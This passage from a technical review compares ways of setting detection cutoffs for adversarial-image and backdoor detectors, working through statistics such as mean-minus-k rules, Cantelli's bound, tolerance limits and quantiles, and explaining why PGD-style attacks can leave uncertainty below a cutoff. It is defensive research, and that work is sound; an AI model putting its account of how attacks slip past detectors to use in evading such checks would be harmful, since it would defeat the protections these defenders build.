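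They leave further attacks to future work, which they say could help show how generally the method applies. All three attacks they used rely on gradients, and unlike DeepFool, none searches for the smallest possible change.

### Choosing a cutoff from clean and attacked scores together

In its usual sense, information gain measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about which group an item belongs to. For a cutoff, it is the entropy of the clean/attacked label before the split minus the average entropy on the two sides, weighted by the number of images on each side. Calculating it requires labelled images of both kinds.

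*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) uses a different criterion to choose the cutoff. Its score measures how much the network's output changes when the image is transformed. The method tries each training image's score as the cutoff and keeps the one that gives the highest product of the share of attacked images flagged and the share of clean images passed. The attacked images came from CW, FGSM and BIM, with 480 from each for choosing the cutoff and another 120 from each for testing, so the test set contained no unseen attacks.

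The two criteria can disagree even on the ten images of the earlier example.

| Cutoff | Accuracy | Information gain | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 8 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 8 of 10 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 0.13 | 8 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the same at all three cutoffs. The product is highest at 0.06, where each group has one error. Information gain is highest at 0.035 and 0.13, which tie because each leaves one side of the split with only one kind of image. No attacked image scores below 0.035 and no clean image scores above 0.13, so a detector could also reasonably use these values as its low and high cutoffs and check the images in between. Alshemali and colleagues don't state whether they chose their pair this way.

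All three criteria also depend on the mix of images or on the importance given to each kind of error. *Feature Squeezing* warns against choosing the cutoff with the best training accuracy, since most images in real use are legitimate. It sets its cutoff using only legitimate images.

### Standard deviations measured from clean scores

The mean-minus-k formula also appears in work on backdoors. A backdoored network gives an attacker's chosen label whenever an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) sets a cutoff of $\mu - h\sigma$, but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of clean images' scores, and low scores are suspicious. The user tries several values of $h$ on a second set of validation images and picks one by its false alarm rate. If there is no second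 set, the paper allows "any reasonable number" for $h$.

The arithmetic is the same, but increasing the multiple has the opposite effect. In the backdoor detector, a larger $h$ moves the cutoff away from the clean images and reduces false alarms. In an uncertainty alarm calibrated on attacks, a larger $k$ moves the cutoff away from the attacked images and towards the clean ones, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. The effect of a "two standard deviations" cutoff therefore depends on which images' scores were used to compute it and on which side of it the alarm goes off.

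Other detectors also set their cutoffs relative to clean images. *Attack as Defense* (2021) attacks each incoming image and records how much effort this takes, since adversarial images tend to be easier to attack than clean ones. It flags an image if the effort is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the clean mean. According to the paper, this should hold up better against unseen attacks because no attacked image influences the cutoff. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add weak noise to medical scans and flag a scan if the network's output changes by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean scans. They chose two because about 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean, but they recommend choosing the cutoff by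 hand for each model and problem.

### The average of attacked scores

Setting $k$ to zero leaves the plain average, which Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) propose as a simple cutoff in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Santhanam and Grnarova train both on clean images only, then use the discriminator as the detector because it scores most real images near 1 and attacked images lower. A low score therefore suggests an attack. The score measures how real an image looks to the discriminator, not how uncertain the classifier is.

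One suggested way to set the cutoff is to attack some or all of the images in the dataset with any method, such as FGSM, and average the discriminator's scores. An average is a lenient cutoff. If the attacked images' scores are spread evenly around it, about half of those images will score above it and be missed. Using the maximum would catch every attacked image in the calibration sample, but one outlier could raise the cutoff so far that many clean images fall below it and are flagged too.

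Santhanam and Grnarova therefore mention a family of averages between the two. In its standard form, for discriminator scores $d_1, \dots, d_n$, it is:

$$\tau_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the cutoff is 0.30 with $p = 1$ (the ordinary average), 0.37 with $p = 2$ and 0.54 with $p = 10$. A higher $p$ moves the cutoff towards the clean images, as a higher $k$ does in the mean-minus-k rule.

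Santhanam and Grnarova allow any attack to be used to set the cutoff because the discriminator's score depends only on where an image lies, not on how someone made it. If two attacks put their images in the same region, the images will have similar scores, and a cutoff from one attack will suit the other. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that different attacks do put their images in the same region. Santhanam and Grnarova accept that a discriminator can give high scores to regions far from any training image, so attacked images in one of those regions would pass the cutoff.

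The experiments covered five attacks on four datasets, and in every case attacked images tended to score lower than real ones. Attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more also tended to produce images with lower discriminator scores. On CIFAR-10, PGD cut the accuracy from 78% to 6%, while the virtual adversary method, which looks for the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, cut it only to 45%. A cutoff averaged over scores from the more damaging attack would probably be lower and miss more images from the milder one. The paper shows the score distributions but gives no detection or false alarm rate at the proposed cutoff.

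Failed attacks also complicate this average. A footnote defines adversarial samples as those that reduce accuracy by at least 20%, a threshold the authors call arbitrary. Accuracy is measured over a batch of images, so a batch can meet this definition even if many of the individual attacks in it failed. The paper's plots of the scores also include failed attacks.

More recent papers differ on whether the choice of calibration attack matters. *HalluProbe* (2026), which detects backdoors in models that answer questions about images, calibrates its cutoff on one attack and applies it to others. Its accuracy changed only marginally with the choice of calibration attack. The paper's tentative explanation is that the method pushes the scores of clean and backdoored models far apart. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) calls calibration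 on adversarial data infeasible because defenders don't know the distribution of adversarial inputs in real use.

These positions are compatible if the importance of which attack is used to set the cutoff depends on the size of the gap between clean and attacked images' scores. When every clean image scores below 0.05 and every attacked image above 0.30, any cutoff in between works equally well, whichever attack was used to set it. Uncertainty scores often have no such gap. On CIFAR-10, a cutoff set at the average score of Feinman and colleagues' BIM images at the decision boundary would be of little use for detecting the images they attacked for longer, even though both sets came from the same attack.

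### The noise level at which variance rises

Carannante and colleagues compute two cutoffs from the output variance of their Bayesian networks. The static cutoff is the average output variance on clean test images that the network classifies correctly. The statistical cutoff instead depends on images perturbed with Gaussian noise or FGSM at increasing strengths.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the variance at each attack strength with the variance on the undisturbed images. The test ranks the changes in individual images by size and checks whether increases account for more of the total rank than chance would explain. The cutoff is the average variance at the attack strength where the increase becomes significant at the 99% confidence level.

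They tested both cutoffs on three versions of the network that carries variances through its layers, on Monte Carlo dropout, and on Bayes by Backprop. The table compares the simplest version with dropout. The two rates come from pooled sets of images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and rotation.

| Network and dataset | Static cutoff | Statistical cutoff | Misclassified images flagged | Correctly classified images flagged |
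|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried variance, MNIST | 5.52 | 10.21 | 82% | 25% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 0.000066 | 0.00017 | 40% | 34% |
| Carried variance, CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 90% | 31% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 51% | 46% |

On MNIST the other two versions did slightly better, flagging 84% of misclassified images and 23% of correctly classified ones. Bayes by Backprop flagged 35% and 26%, respectively. On both datasets, dropout flagged correct predictions almost as often as wrong ones. Alshemali and colleagues had much better results with dropout on MNIST, but they were detecting attacks instead of corruptions, and they also used the crops.

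On MNIST, the static cutoff for carried variance is more than 80,000 times the one for dropout, so a cutoff calibrated on one of these networks would be useless on the other.

The error rates are limited evidence about attacks because the corrupted images are not adversarial. The paper also reports only one pair of rates for each network, although it describes them as covering both cutoffs. The statistical cutoff is always higher, so it can never flag more images than the static one. Identical rates would mean that almost no image scored between the two cutoffs, which is hard to believe when one is nearly twice the other.

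A larger problem is that both cutoffs are averages over many images, while the alarm is applied to one image at a time. If the variances of correctly classified clean images were spread evenly around their average, the static cutoff would flag half of those images. The false alarm rate is lower when a few very high variances pull the average up. For example, if nine images have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 41, the average is 5 and the alarm flags only one image in ten. Carannante and colleagues report few false alarms on clean images in most cases, which suggests that their variances are skewed in this way. But the defender doesn't choose the false alarm rate, which depends on how the variances happen to be distributed.

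The significance test doesn't solve this. The 99% is the confidence that variances have risen overall, not the share of disturbed images that exceed the cutoff. Whether the test reaches that level also depends on the number of images. Suppose that a slight disturbance raises the variance of 52% of the images and lowers it for the rest. In a simpler test that only counts increases, 52 out of 100 would be unremarkable, since chance alone typically moves the count by about 5 from the expected 50. With 10,000 images, 5,200 increases would be highly significant, since chance typically moves the count by only 50 from the expected 5,000.

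The signed-rank test also becomes more sensitive with more images. A defender with a larger test set will therefore detect a rise at a weaker disturbance and set a lower cutoff, closer to the clean average, even with the same network and attack. On CIFAR-10, the dropout cutoff moved only from 0.009 to 0.01. This kind of test suits questions about a batch, such as whether today's images differ from last week's, but an alarm for single images needs a summary of how individual scores are distributed.

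### A quantile of scores under attack

A quantile provides the cutoff directly. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide whether an image is a real photograph or could have come from an AI image generator. Its system searches for an input that would make a known generator reproduce the image, then measures how closely the result matches. If the match is close, the system does not certify the image, because anyone with that generator could have made it. If every known generator fails to reproduce the image, the system certifies it as authentic.

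The resulting authenticity score measures how hard the image is to reconstruct, not how uncertain a model is. Someone trying to pass off a generated image as real wants a high authenticity score, while someone evading an uncertainty alarm wants a low uncertainty score.

Hashmi and colleagues calculate two cutoffs for each generator. The safety cutoff is the 99th percentile of the scores of ordinary generated images, so that about 1% of them would wrongly get a certificate. For the security cutoff, they first attack the same images with PGD at 8/255, changing the pixels to raise the authenticity score as far as possible, and then take the 99th percentile again:

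$$\tau_{\text{security}} = \text{Quantile}_{0.99}\left\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} a(x_i+\delta)\right\}$$

Here $a$ is the authenticity score and $x_i$ is a generated image. PGD can only approximate the maximum. The attack raised the cutoff for the generator SD3 Medium from 0.0365 to 0.038. An uncertainty alarm meant to catch 99% of attacked images would instead use the 1st percentile of their uncertainty scores as its cutoff. Neither method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution or needs a multiple of the standard deviation.

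The earlier methods of Alshemali and colleagues, Santhanam and Grnarova, and Carannante and colleagues all use attacks aimed at the classifier, which change the detector's score only as a side effect. Hashmi and colleagues instead aim the calibration attack at the detector's own score. A defender with an uncertainty alarm could do the same by searching for images that the classifier mislabels with as little uncertainty as possible.

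The higher security cutoff also helped with one change that was not an attack. Of 24 ordinary changes to generated images, such as cropping, compression and added text, only strong Gaussian noise scored above the safety cutoff, and its score of 0.0366 was still below the security cutoff. In another test, an attacker generated 100 images from one prompt and picked the one with the highest score. Refining that image with PGD raised its score only from 0.0148 to 0.0154.

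The 1% bound applies only to the attack used in calibration. Hashmi and colleagues state that a stronger optimizer or a new class of attack may exceed the cutoff, and the defender would then have to recalibrate. Even for the known attack, the bound is an estimate from a limited sample. The calibration set contains 200 images from each of five generators, and only two images in a sample of 200 lie above the 99th percentile, so one or two unusual scores can move that percentile. Generating more images from the same attack can reduce this error, but it doesn't show how a different attack would score.

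## Why the cutoff sits several standard deviations below the mean

A cutoff at the attacked images' mean score misses about half of them if their scores are spread evenly around the mean, so the defender subtracts a margin. Measuring the margin in standard deviations makes it wider for scattered scores than for tightly grouped ones, and lets the defender use the same number of standard deviations, $k$, for scores on very different scales.

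How many attacks a given $k$ catches depends on the shape of the distribution of scores, especially at its low end.

### Detection rates for normally distributed scores

Suppose the attacked images' scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then $Z = (u - m)/s$, which measures each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, follows the standard normal distribution. The alarm flags an image when $u > m - ks$, which is the same as $Z > -k$. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the detection rate is

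$$P(u > m - ks) = P(Z > -k) = \Phi(k)$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $k$. This gives 84.1% for $k = 1$, 97.7% for $k = 2$ and 99.87% for $k = 3$.

In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.7% within three, with the rest split evenly between high and low values. An uncertainty alarm misses only the attack images that score too low, so it misses about 2.5% of them with a cutoff two standard deviations below the mean and 0.15% with a cutoff three below.

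Each increase of 1 in $k$ moves the cutoff the same distance towards the clean images but catches fewer additional attacks than the one before. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 catches another 1,359 of every 10,000 attacked images, raising it to 3 catches another 214, and raising it to 4 catches only 13 more.

Many researchers assume that scores are roughly normal, which can be noticeably inaccurate in practice. *DAFAR* (2021), which computes an anomaly score from how badly a network reconstructs an image, reports approximately normal scores and sets its cutoffs on that basis. But when Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a two-standard-deviation cutoff, the share of clean scans flagged ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% across their tests, instead of staying near 5%.

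### A bound for any distribution

Cantelli's inequality limits the share of misses without assuming a normal distribution. TU Berlin's *Chebyshev's Inequality*, an online textbook page, states it for a quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(X - \mu \geq a) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2}$$

This concerns values far above the mean, but it applies equally to values far below it, since reversing the sign of every score swaps the two ends. Setting $a = ks$ gives the largest possible share of missed attacks:

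$$P(u \leq m - ks) \leq \frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

A short proof appears in the work of Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Let $D = (m - u)/s$ be the number of standard deviations by which a score falls short of the mean. The alarm misses an image when $D \geq k$. Now consider

$$\left(\frac{1 + kD}{1 + k^2}\right)^2$$

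The quantity $(1 + kD)^2/(1 + k^2)^2$ is at least 1 for every missed image and never negative for the others, so its average is at least the share of misses. Since $D$ averages 0 and $D^2$ averages 1, $(1 + kD)^2$ averages $1 + k^2$. The share of misses is therefore at most $(1 + k^2)/(1 + k^2)^2 = 1/(1 + k^2)$.

Ion and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for distributions with a single peak. For the values of $k$ below, this bound is four ninths of Cantelli's bound.

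| $k$ | Missed if scores are normal | Most that any distribution can miss | Most that a single-peaked distribution can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 3.8% | 1.7% |

Cantelli's limit is about nine times the figure for a normal distribution at $k = 2$ and about 74 times at $k = 3$, and the ratio keeps growing with $k$. A claim that a detector catches 99.87% of attacks therefore relies much more on the normal assumption than a claim that it catches 97.7%.

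For $k = 3$, a distribution reaches Cantelli's limit exactly only if a tenth of the images score three standard deviations below the mean and the rest score a third of a standard deviation above it. With a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06, 10% of images score 0.12 and 90% score 0.32. The cutoff is 0.12, so the alarm misses the whole lower group. Real scores are unlikely to fall on exactly two values, but a calibration sample could look roughly like this if most attacks stopped at the decision boundary and a few went well past it.

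Guaranteeing a 99% detection rate with Cantelli's inequality requires a $k$ of 9.95, compared with 2.33 for normally distributed scores. With the same mean and standard deviation, the cutoff would be about −0.30, and the alarm would flag every image.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the calculations assume all scores are normally distributed. Attacked images in the calibration sample have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Clean images have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The last column shows an unseen attack with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

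| $k$ | Cutoff | Known attack caught | Clean images flagged | Unseen attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 50% | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 0.18 | 97.7% | under 0.001% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 99.87% | 1% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 99.997% | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | every positive score | every positive score | every positive score |

At $k = 3$, for example, the cutoff is $(0.12 - 0.05)/0.03 = 2.33$ clean standard deviations above the clean mean. If the clean scores are normally distributed, the false alarm rate is about 1%.

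The mean scores of the clean and attacked images are 0.25 apart, which is 4.17 times the standard deviation of the attacked images' scores. If $k$ is larger than 4.17, the cutoff falls below the clean mean and the alarm flags more than half of the clean images. The largest useful $k$ therefore depends on the clean scores.

A defender who looked only at the known attack and the clean images might reasonably choose either $k = 2$ or $k = 3$, but the choice makes a big difference when attacks are rare. Suppose a million images arrive and one in 1,000 is attacked, always with the known attack. At $k = 2$, the alarm catches 977 of the 1,000 attacks and flags about 7 clean images, so 99% of its alarms are real. At $k = 3$, it catches 999 attacks but also flags about 9,800 clean images, so only 9% of its alarms are real. Moving from $k = 2$ to $k = 3$ therefore adds about 450 false alarms for each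 additional attack caught.

If all 1,000 attacks came from the unseen method instead, the alarm would catch 23 of them at $k = 2$ and 309 at $k = 3$. The larger margin catches more mainly because it moves the cutoff closer to the clean images. At $k = 3$, attacks would trigger about 3% of the alarms.

### Skewed scores

Uncertainty scores can't be negative, and some also have a maximum. Either limit can make the distribution of scores lopsided, which affects misses and false alarms differently.

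Predictive entropy has a maximum of 0.693 when there are two classes. An attack that stops near the decision boundary produces many scores just below this maximum, with a tail of lower ones. Suppose the gap between the maximum and the score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The scores then have a mean of 0.643 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the defender measures both correctly and sets the cutoff three standard deviations below the mean ($k = 3$), at 0.493, the alarm misses 1.8% of the attacked images. That is almost 14 times the 0.13% it would miss if the scores were normally distributed.

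A long tail of high scores raises the standard deviation and so lowers the cutoff, even though the alarm would catch those very uncertain images anyway. The cutoff reaches zero when $k$ equals the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the scores of attacked images follow an exponential distribution starting at zero, their mean and standard deviation are equal, so $k = 1$ puts the cutoff at zero.

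Taking logarithms of the scores first can help. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2016) describes how to do this for data whose logarithms are normally distributed, by calculating the limit from the logarithms and then converting it back. Suppose the logarithms of the attacked scores have a mean of −1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw scores then have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the ordinary rule with $k = 2$ gives a cutoff of about −0.02. Applied to the logarithms, the same rule gives $e^{-2.3}$, or 0.10, and misses only 2.3% of the attacked images. The converted cutoff is always positive, though the method can't handle scores of exactly zero.

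Skew in the clean scores also affects false alarms. In the worked example, the normal distribution for clean images puts almost 5% of their scores below zero, which is impossible. If the logarithms of the clean scores are normal instead, and the raw scores still have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the false alarm rate at $k = 3$ rises from 1% to 3.2%. At $k = 2$ it rises from less than 0.001% to about 0.5%, which reduces the share of alarms that are real from 99% to 17% when one image in 1,000 is attacked.

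A defender can avoid this last error by counting false alarms on real clean images instead of calculating them from a curve.

### Cutoffs from small samples

The defender has only estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so a different set of attacked images would give a different cutoff. For normal scores and $n$ calibration images, the cutoff's standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is approximately

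$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{k^2}{2(n-1)}}$$

The first term comes from the error in the mean and the second from the error in the standard deviation, which the rule multiplies by $k$. With 100 images and $k = 3$, the terms are 0.010 and 0.045, so most of the variation comes from the error in the standard deviation. The standard error is 0.24 standard deviations.

In the worked example, the standard error of 0.24 standard deviations is about 0.014, so moving the cutoff of 0.12 by one standard error puts it at about 0.106 or 0.134. With a cutoff of 0.106, the alarm flags 3.1% of clean images and catches 44% of images from the unseen attack. With a cutoff of 0.134, it flags 0.25% and catches 20%. Detection of the known attack stays above 99.7% at both cutoffs.

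A defender can choose a larger $k$ to allow for a small sample. Statisticians call the resulting cutoff a lower tolerance limit. It has the same form as the mean-minus-$k$ rule, but $k$ depends on the number of images, the share of scores that should lie above the limit, and how confident the defender wants to be of reaching that share. For 99% detection with 95% confidence, Young gives $k$ as 3.98 for 10 images and 3.30 for 20. The same formula gives about 2.68 for 100 images. The table applies these values to the worked example, assuming that each sample has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

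| Calibration images | $k$ | Cutoff | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 0.061 | 36% |
| 20 | 3.30 | 0.102 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.68 | 0.139 | 0.15% |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 0.160 | 0.01% |

A defender who calibrates on a small sample must therefore accept many more false alarms to get the same assurance. Generating attacked images usually takes only computing time, so defenders have little reason to stop at 10 or 20.

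Perfect detection on the calibration images is also weak evidence that the cutoff is right. When the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $n$, as in the mean-minus-k rule, no score in a sample can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. For ten images that limit is 3, so none of them can score below a cutoff with $k = 3$. The same applies to five images and $k = 2$.

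Fresh images from the same attack make a better test, but confirming a very low miss rate takes many of them. If the alarm catches all of 100 fresh images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Confirming the 0.13% that the normal distribution gives for $k = 3$ would take about 2,200 images with no misses.

### Pooling unlike attacks

Adding the second attack in the worked example to the calibration sample distorts the cutoff, as pooling did in the previous section's example. An equal mixture has a mean of 0.20, and its variance is the average variance within the attacks plus the variance between their means:

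$$\frac{0.06^2 + 0.04^2}{2} + 0.10^2 = 0.0026 + 0.0100 = 0.0126$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.112, and almost four fifths of the variance comes from the difference between the attacks. At $k = 3$ the cutoff is about −0.14, so the alarm flags everything. Either attack alone would give a higher cutoff, 0.12 for the first and −0.02 for the second.

The cutoff also depends on the proportions of the mixture. If the second attack supplies only 10% of the images, the cutoff at $k = 3$ is 0.029 and the alarm flags 76% of clean images. If it supplies none, the cutoff is 0.12 and the alarm flags 1%. A defender may have chosen these proportions for convenience, without knowing how often each attack will occur.

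*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* compares entropy scores for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with 200 attacked images for each. The scores for BIM, PGD and two other iterative attacks closely resembled those of clean images, while the scores for the other five were more distinct. A single mean and standard deviation for all 1,800 attacked images would therefore describe neither group well.

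Setting a separate cutoff for each attack helps less here than in the previous section's example. With $k = 2$, the cutoffs are 0.18 for the first attack and 0.02 for the second. The lower cutoff catches at least 97.7% of each attack's images, but it also flags 84% of clean images, because the second attack's scores overlap heavily with the clean ones.

Separate cutoffs reveal that overlap but can't remove it. No single cutoff on this score catches nearly all images from the second attack without flagging many clean ones, even though the AUC for separating the two groups is 0.84, which might look acceptable. The defender has to accept more missed attacks or find a better score.

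### Quantiles of attacked scores

A low quantile of the attacked images' scores, such as the 5th percentile, doesn't require assuming a normal distribution. It also can't fall below the lowest score in the sample, so it is never negative, and a few extremely high scores barely affect it.

A percentile cutoff requires more data than a mean-minus-k cutoff. For 100 normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 0.21 standard deviations. The mean-minus-k rule with $k = 1.645$ aims for the same detection rate, but its standard error is about 0.15 because it uses every score to estimate the mean and standard deviation, while the percentile depends mainly on the few lowest scores.

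The difference is greater for stricter targets. A defender who uses the lowest attacked score as the cutoff needs 299 images to be 95% confident of catching at least 99% of attacks from the same distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, Young's multiple of 3.98 gives the same confidence from only 10 images, although the cutoff is much lower. If they are not, the actual confidence may be below 95%.

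A quantile cutoff can also miss most images from an attack that is rare in the pooled calibration sample. Suppose 95% of the calibration images come from the first attack in the worked example and 5% from the second. A cutoff at the 5th percentile of the mixture, about 0.149, catches 95% of the attacked images overall, as intended, but misses 89% of those from the second attack. Including the second attack would lower the mean-minus-k cutoff, often too far, but can leave the quantile almost unchanged.

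A defender can avoid this by taking a quantile for each attack and using the lowest as the cutoff. With a 5% miss rate for each attack, the two quantiles are 0.201 and 0.034. The lower one still flags 70% of clean images because the second attack's scores are so close to the clean ones. When a defender can easily generate several hundred images per attack, separate quantiles are usually safer, since they require no assumption about the low end of the distribution.

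### An attack outside the sample

Neither a quantile nor a larger $k$ provides any assurance about an attack that the sample doesn't represent. If an unseen attack's scores are normal with mean $m'$ and standard deviation $s'$, its detection rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m' - \tau}{s'}\right)$$

The defender knows the cutoff $\tau$ but not the other two numbers. In the worked example, catching 97.7% of the unseen attack would require a cutoff of 0.02, which corresponds to a $k$ of 4.67 for the known attack. The defender could not have worked out that value from the known attack's scores.

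Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, but it requires that distribution's own mean and standard deviation. At $k = 3$, it limits misses to 10% for the attack used to set the cutoff. The alarm in the example can miss 69% of the unseen attack without contradicting the inequality, because the defender calculated the cutoff from a different attack's mean and standard deviation.

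The margin therefore protects only against variation within the sampled attacks. It may also catch an unseen attack whose scores are slightly lower, but how much lower they can be is a matter of luck. Some attacks produce images that score lower than clean ones, as PGD did in tests by Schweighofer and colleagues. Against such an attack, a cutoff low enough to catch most of the attacked images would flag an even larger share of the clean ones.

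## Attacks that leave uncertainty below the cutoff

An attacker can evade an uncertainty-based detector without knowing it exists. Attacks designed only to cause a wrong label produce widely varying levels of uncertainty, and some leave the image with less uncertainty than the clean original. Lowering the cutoff can help detect attacks that raise uncertainty too little to reach it, but it doesn't help with attacks that reduce uncertainty.

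### Small rises and reversals

An attack may raise uncertainty scores by less than the attacks in the calibration sample did, as in the previous section's worked example. Lowering the cutoff then catches more of the attacked images but also causes more false alarms. Another attack may produce images that score no higher than clean ones. In that case, lowering the cutoff flags at least as large a share of the clean images as of the attacked ones.

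The table adds an invented attack to the worked example. The attack's images have a mean score of 0.03, lower than the clean images' mean of 0.05, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Cutoff | Clean images flagged | Small rise (mean 0.10) caught | Reversal (mean 0.03) caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1% | 31% | almost none |
| 0.08 | 16% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 89% | 16% |
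| 0.02 | 84% | 98% | 69% |

A cutoff of 0.08 catches 69% of the attacked images whose uncertainty rises only slightly, but it also flags 16% of clean images. That false alarm rate is too high for most systems, though a defender more worried about missed attacks might accept it. In the reversal, where attacked images tend to have lower uncertainty than clean ones, the detection rate is below the false alarm rate at every positive cutoff. Flagging the same share of clean and attacked images at random would therefore catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms.

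A defender can't distinguish these failures from the scores of attacked images alone. A quick check is to compute the AUC of the uncertainty score for attacked against clean images. If the AUC is well above 0.5, a lower cutoff should help, but if it is at or below 0.5, a lower cutoff usually won't.

### Why pushing further lowers uncertainty

FGSM and PGD are designed to maximize the classifier's loss, which keeps growing after the predicted label has changed. In a two-class model, this growth always lowers the entropy. When the wrong class has a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 and the entropy is at its maximum, also 0.693. At 0.9, the loss is 2.3 and the entropy is 0.325. At 0.999, the loss is 6.9 and the entropy is 0.008.

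With more classes, the loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so an attack could in principle spread the rest evenly and leave the entropy high. The gradient works against this. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $y$ is the true class, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_c} = p_c \;\;(c \neq y), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

The wrong class with the highest probability therefore gets the strongest push. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.2 and two wrong classes have 0.6 and 0.2. If an attack could move the logits directly, one step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.06, 0.77 and 0.17. The entropy would fall from 0.95 to 0.68, and further steps would widen the leading class's margin.

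FGSM takes one long step in the direction it calculates at the clean image. Because the network's response is nonlinear, that step may end far from the point where the loss is highest. PGD recalculates the direction at every step, so it can adjust for the nonlinearity and move the image far into the wrong class.

Averaging predictions over several versions of a model doesn't necessarily keep uncertainty above the cutoff, because an attacker can maximize the loss of the average prediction. Suppose nine of ten dropout passes give the true class a probability near zero, but the tenth still gives it 0.9. The average is then at least 0.09, so the loss is at most about 2.4. To raise the loss above that, the attack has to lower the true class's probability in the tenth pass too. In a two-class model, every pass must then give the wrong class a high probability, so both entropy and mutual information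 fall toward zero. With more classes, the passes could favor different wrong classes, so some uncertainty may remain.

In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared attacks including FGSM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack, the suite used by RobustBench, at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, attacks that reached a higher loss tended to leave lower entropy, and most attacks left low entropy. DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, was among the weaker attacks that left higher entropy. Some of this correlation is expected because loss and entropy both depend on the predicted probabilities, so the error rates are better evidence. The model made few mistakes on clean images with low entropy, but its error rate on PGD images was high even at very low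 entropy.

### Half clean, half attacked

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of Bayesian uncertainty against ordinary attacks. They trained Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference. They describe function-space variational inference as the state of the art among approximate methods. It fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of treating its weights separately.

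The attacks had L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow for the larger network used on CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps, each using the average prediction of 10 sampled networks, and was designed only to reduce accuracy.

Each test set was half clean and half attacked. The researchers removed the images with the highest predictive entropy, varying the share removed from 0% to 99% instead of fixing a cutoff, and measured the share of remaining images that the network labelled correctly. Average selective accuracy is the mean of these results over all removal rates. If uncertainty exposes attacks, misclassified images are removed first and accuracy on the rest rises.

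Suppose the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Feng and colleagues put the average selective accuracy at 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for random removal and 12.5% for a detector that removes all the clean images first. The highest and lowest figures assume that accuracy changes linearly as images are removed, which isn't quite right, because the number of remaining images shrinks too. Removing 25 attacked images from a set of 100, half of them attacked, leaves 50 correct answers out of 75, or 67%, whereas a straight line gives 75%. The correct limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%.

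| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
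| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
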